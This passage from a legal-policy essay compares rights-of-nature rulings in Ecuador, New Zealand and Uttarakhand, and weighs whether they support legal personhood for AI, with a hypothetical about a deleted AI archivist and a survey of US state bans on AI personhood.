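Bar and Bench reports a second objection, that both rivers also flow through other states, where Uttarakhand has no jurisdiction. Krishna (2017), in *Aren't Rivers Juristic, Legal Persons And Living Entities?*, calls this myopic, because by the same logic India could not claim full jurisdiction over a river it shares with Nepal and Bangladesh. Krishna may be right about river basins, but this argument does not explain why two Uttarakhand officials should speak for a river that mostly runs through other states. The government did not object to river personhood itself. *Ganga, Jamuna not living entities* (The Independent, Bangladesh, 2017) quotes a state minister as saying "we are not against according of living entity status" to the rivers.

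On 7 July 2017 Chief Justice J.S. Khehar and Justice D.Y. Chandrachud issued a one-sentence order, which Krishna quotes: "In the meantime, the operation of the impugned order shall remain stayed." A stay suspends a ruling while an appeal is pending but does not overturn it. The two judges did not decide whether a river can be a legal person, so the Independent's headline was wrong. Firstpost's *SC stays Uttarakhand HC order declaring rivers Ganga and Yamuna* (2017) was also wrong to say in its text that the Court had "reversed" the ruling. The legal reporters at Bar and Bench and SCC Online correctly described a stay. The appeal was still pending in September 2017, and unless the Supreme Court has decided it since, the *Salim* ruling remains suspended.

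The status of *Miglani* is less clear. The stay applies to the order under appeal, *Salim*. *Miglani* was a separate case, and its ruling covers every river in Uttarakhand. If no court has suspended that ruling, the Ganges and the Yamuna may still be legal persons within the state.

| | Ecuador | New Zealand (Whanganui River) | India (Uttarakhand rulings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the rights | Nature in general | The river, as Te Awa Tupua | *Salim*: the Ganges, the Yamuna and their tributaries. *Miglani*: also glaciers, forests, air and other natural features |
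| Who may act | Any person, community, people or nation | Te Pou Tupua, whose two members the iwi and the Crown appoint jointly | Named guardians, mostly officials |
| Does the entity bear duties? | No | Yes, but some older liabilities stay with the Crown | Yes, those of "a living person", which the court did not define |
| In force? | Yes | Yes | *Salim*: stayed in July 2017, with the appeal still pending that September. *Miglani*: unclear |

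## Arguments from nature's rights to AI legal personhood

For the debate about AI, Ecuador, New Zealand and India show at least that a legal system can give rights or personhood to something without a mind, which hardly anyone disputes. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, lists temples in India, a river in New Zealand and "the entire ecosystem of Ecuador" as non-human legal persons, though the term fits Ecuador only loosely. He writes that a state could add AI systems to the list, but that no state has to and for now none should.

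Chesterman considers two reasons for making an entity a legal person, that doing so is useful and that the entity deserves it. He finds neither sufficient for AI. Trading programs already conclude contracts for their users without being persons. If a self-driving car were liable for its own crashes, the manufacturer could direct victims' claims to a legal person with no assets. On whether AI deserves personhood, he argues that no AI system has shown evidence of consciousness. He describes river personhood as combining both reasons, a fiction "designed to safeguard rather than empower", and suggests that the same logic could support laws against wantonly destroying social robots. Such laws would not need to make robots persons, since animal cruelty laws protect animals even though they are property.

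The historian Yuval Noah Harari used the same examples as a warning at Davos in January 2026. In Digital Watch's transcript, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he says that personhood for rivers and Hindu gods was only a legal fiction, because humans made all the decisions. He argues that AI systems will soon be able to manage a bank account, file a lawsuit or run a corporation with no human involved. This difference is a serious problem for the analogy. New Zealand could safely give a river a fund because the river cannot spend it. Harari's warning applies less to a version of AI legal personhood in which a human guardian keeps control, as Te Pou Tupua does for the Whanganui.

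Future of Citizenship, in *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*, agrees that legal personality was designed for groups of humans and fits AI badly. But it objects that under a ban, the law would still have no good way to deal with autonomous systems that are neither people nor groups of people.

### Gellers and the Indian rulings

The political scientist Joshua Gellers makes a stronger claim, that the reasoning in some of the rulings on nature already covers machines. In *Rights for Robots* (2021), he compares four rulings: the Vilcabamba ruling, a 2016 Colombian ruling on the Atrato River, and the two from Uttarakhand.

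Gellers finds little in the Vilcabamba ruling that could apply to anything artificial. The court quoted at length from a speech by Alberto Acosta about the value of ecosystems apart from their usefulness to humans. The Colombian case, which Indigenous and Afro-descendant communities brought over illegal mining and logging, offers slightly more. The court there relied on the communities' right to look after their territory according to their own customs, and Gellers thinks this leaves some room for objects that matter to a culture, whatever they are made of. But the judges didn't extend personhood to such objects, and he concludes that the Latin American rulings support it only for natural entities. He argues that the Indian rulings, by contrast, "unequivocally support recognizing artefactual entities, such as intelligent machines, as legal persons" if society needs it, because the Uttarakhand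 judges stated that "any entity" can be a juristic person under that condition.

India's Supreme Court stayed the first Uttarakhand ruling within four months, and a suspended ruling is weak authority for extending personhood to a new class of things. Gellers mentions the stay only in an endnote, which wrongly says that the Court overturned the ruling. His argument still has support from the older Supreme Court judgment that the "any entity" language comes from, and from the personhood of idols, which are artefacts too, because the stay affects neither. But in the suspended ruling, the Uttarakhand judges went further than those cases by creating a legal person to meet a new social need, which is the step an advocate of AI legal personhood would most want to copy.

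Gellers himself sees weaknesses in "societal need". Judges tend to invoke it only after the damage has begun, as in Uttarakhand, and critics can accuse unelected judges of overriding the public. He also doubts whether judges would be as bold about machines as about environmental destruction. He ultimately proposes a framework that combines several criteria.

Gellers also considers redefining nature. Some environmental theorists argue that humans have changed the planet so much that the natural environment can't be separated from the built one. If so, robots are part of the environment too. Gellers acknowledges that none of the four rulings redefined nature in this way. The redefinition would also have a strange result in Ecuador, because copper mines would count as nature along with data centres, and Article 71 would protect the mines from attempts to close them.

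### Rivers for rights, ships for liability

AI legal personhood may not need to rest on a single precedent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society can separate. The model is property law, in which someone can have the right to use land but not to sell it. Likewise, a legislature could make an AI system answerable for damage without giving it the right to vote.

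Leibo and colleagues use the Whanganui River as a model for duties that people could owe to an AI. In Māori legal thought, the river is an ancestor that has shaped the lives of the people along it, and they owe it care in return. Leibo and colleagues imagine a similar relationship with a "digital elder", an AI that has kept a community's history and taught its children for generations. They use ships as a model for holding an AI itself liable. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victim. They suggest that a court could similarly seize the money or "arrest" the software of an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives its owner.

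Separating the two kinds of obligation is sensible, but the comparison with the river relies on a relationship between people and AI that does not yet exist. Whanganui Māori regarded the river as an ancestor long before Parliament recognised it. Unlike attachment to the river, attachment to an AI system may also be something that its maker designed and profits from, and Leibo and colleagues themselves warn that companion AIs can exploit emotional bonds.

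### The objection that the river is not the person

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, argue that rivers are the wrong precedent. They distinguish persons that the law creates, such as companies, from persons that the law recognises, such as humans. A court can dissolve a grandfather's art supply business, for example, but not the grandfather. River persons, in their view, belong with companies, because the legal person is strictly an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, and the river itself remains an object. A legislature can abolish the organisation by decree, but not the river. Similarly, if lawmakers set up a legal person for a chatbot, the chatbot would still be an object with no legal say in what that person did.

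They also object that the law can take back the rights it gives to a created person, which makes such rights a poor safeguard against abuses such as slavery. They add that the Whanganui arrangement draws on the historical relationship between the river and its people, whereas a new technology has no traditional custodians.

These objections fit some of the legal systems better than others. In New Zealand the river itself is the legal person, and Te Pou Tupua only acts for it. Ecuador did not set up an organisation, and nature's rights there are harder to remove than a company's because they are in the constitution. Not every system depends on traditional custodians, either. Two foreign landowners sued on behalf of the Vilcabamba River, and Uttarakhand relied mostly on officials.

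The objection is more persuasive as a point about practice. Humans can manage a river's affairs without consulting it because it makes no requests and, as Alexander and colleagues put it, "no one wants to marry the river". An AI system may well make requests, and its guardians would have to decide how much weight to give them while the law still regards the system as an object.

Leibo and colleagues could reply with the test they borrow from the philosopher William James, which is whether a distinction makes any practical difference. If a court will stop a company from deleting an AI agent, it may not matter whether the legal person is the agent or an office that represents it. They could add that lawmakers are free to make some of the rights in the bundle very hard to remove. Gellers could answer the point about custodians with the writers he cites, who use Indigenous ideas of kinship to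 include machines among a community's relations. Custodians might then emerge in time. That would help only where a community sees its machines this way, and Gellers admits that courts may struggle to decide whose idea of kinship to apply.

Alexander and colleagues think today's AI systems should remain legal objects, but they tentatively favour full recognition as legal persons for some future systems with sufficiently human-like abilities. Those systems would have basic rights like those of a natural person, including a right to continued existence and freedom from slavery, and a certificate of existence in place of a birth certificate. The argument does not assume that the systems will be conscious. Alexander and colleagues expect the law to become incoherent if people want to marry robots, free them or leave them money while courts still classify them as things. They leave open which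 systems would qualify. On their account, the legal personhood of rivers does not support this kind of recognition, because rivers are created persons, and a created person can never become a recognised one.

### Rights without duties

Many proposals for AI legal personhood are meant to ensure that victims get paid. Alexander and colleagues recount that in 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Ecuador is no precedent for this, because nature there has rights but no duties, and nobody can sue it. If a delivery robot with the same status ran into a cyclist, the cyclist could not sue the robot, but anyone could sue the cyclist on the robot's behalf for damaging it.

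New Zealand comes closer, since its river can owe debts. The Uttarakhand judges also made their rivers liable, but without saying who would pay.

The remaining precedent is ships, which Alexander and colleagues also dispute. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), naming the casks as defendant let the court decide who should have them, whoever the owners were. It did not mean that the wine was responsible for anything. If this is right, a court might be able to seize an ownerless AI agent's money for its victims without making the agent a person. With or without personhood, the victims would get only what the agent had, so a rule requiring insurance would probably help them more than personhood would.

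### An illustration: the deleted agent

Suppose a company has run an AI agent for eight years as the archivist of a small town. The agent remembers thousands of conversations with residents, some of whom have since died. To save money, the company deletes the agent and its memories. No country discussed here gives an AI agent rights of its own, but suppose first that the legislature had copied Ecuador's articles on the rights of nature and replaced "nature" with "AI agents".

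Anyone could then sue, including a resident, a stranger on another continent or a competitor that wanted to raise the company's costs. A judge who followed the Vilcabamba ruling would make the company prove that it had done no harm, which would be difficult after a deletion because Article 71 requires respect for nature's existence. Cases short of deletion would be harder to decide. The article also protects nature's structure, functions and evolutionary processes, and a routine software update could count either as damage to the agent's structure or as part of its evolution. The judge would also face a question that Ecuador's drafters did not have to consider, because forests can't be copied. The right could belong to the agent with its memories or to the underlying model, which might still be running thousands of other agents.

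If the company had a backup, it could reload the agent in an afternoon, a more complete restoration than any river is likely to get. But because the deletion would then be reversible, the precautionary reasoning in Los Cedros would not have stopped it in advance. Without a backup, the company could at best train a new agent on the town's surviving papers, which would replace the original rather than restore it. Compensating the residents for losing their archivist would not settle the agent's own claim.

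Someone would also have to pay for servers to keep the restored agent running, whereas a river can exist without anyone's help and mostly needs people to stop damaging it. For AI, a right to respect for its existence could therefore become a right to permanent funding.

Under New Zealand's model, the legislature would pass an Act for this agent and appoint two people to act for it, perhaps one nominated by the town and one by the state. They could sue in the agent's name, but the stranger and the competitor could not. The Whanganui Act has no list of rights like Ecuador's, so the clearest claim would concern property. If the Act had transferred the memory files to the agent, as Parliament transferred the Crown's parts of the riverbed to the river, the company would have destroyed the agent's property. The agent's representatives could demand a backup copy or damages. If the company had kept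 ownership of its servers, it could probably have switched the agent off, provided it handed over the files first. A fund like the river's could then pay another company to host the agent.

This would probably protect the agent better than Ecuador's broad right, because it comes with money and with people whose job is to act. But if the files were permanently lost, the legal person might still exist, with two representatives and damages in a bank account but no agent. This makes it hard to deny the distinction Alexander and colleagues draw between the legal person and the thing it stands for.

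### State laws against personhood

Some American legislators have grouped nature with AI to deny legal personhood to both. Idaho was the first state to do this, in 2022. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), Representative Tammy Nichols warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The resulting law, reproduced in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), bars "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" from personhood. It does not affect companies and other entities that Idaho already recognised as legal persons.

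The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) also puts AI and nature in the same provision. It forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for a list of things that starts with AI and includes bodies of water, land, plants, animals, weather and astronomical objects. Nature was the more immediate target. Inside Climate News' *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement* reports that the bill came while activists were campaigning for the shrinking Great Salt Lake to have a right to exist. In KSL's *What is a person?*, the sponsor complained that attorneys and environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon. The ban covers courts as well as lawmakers, so a Utah judge could not recognise a river as a legal person, as the Uttarakhand judges did.

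The Utah law may have a gap. It defines legal personhood as the "rights and obligations" of an individual or of another kind of person, so lawyers for the lake could argue that rights without obligations, as in Ecuador, fall outside the definition. A court would probably be unsympathetic, given what the legislature was trying to stop.

North Dakota passed a law against AI personhood in 2023, and by June 2026 at least nine states had introduced or enacted measures denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The article calls such laws premature and says they close the question permanently, which is an overstatement because a later legislature can repeal them. Liability is another motive for the bans. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that lawmakers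 and legal experts are concerned that companies could use AI persons to escape responsibility. Chesterman shares this concern.

Not all the bills of 2025 and 2026 treat nature and AI together. Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2286*, which resembles a 2025 bill, has almost the same list as Utah's law, including water, land and plants. Oklahoma's House passed its AI bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but the bill seems to have gone no further. High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that a legislator named Maynard hopes to revive some of his AI proposals in a later session. Tennessee's bill, summarised in LegiList's *SB 837* (2026), excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines from the definition of "person", but not rivers or animals. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that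 the governor signed it in April, although The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending at the end of June.
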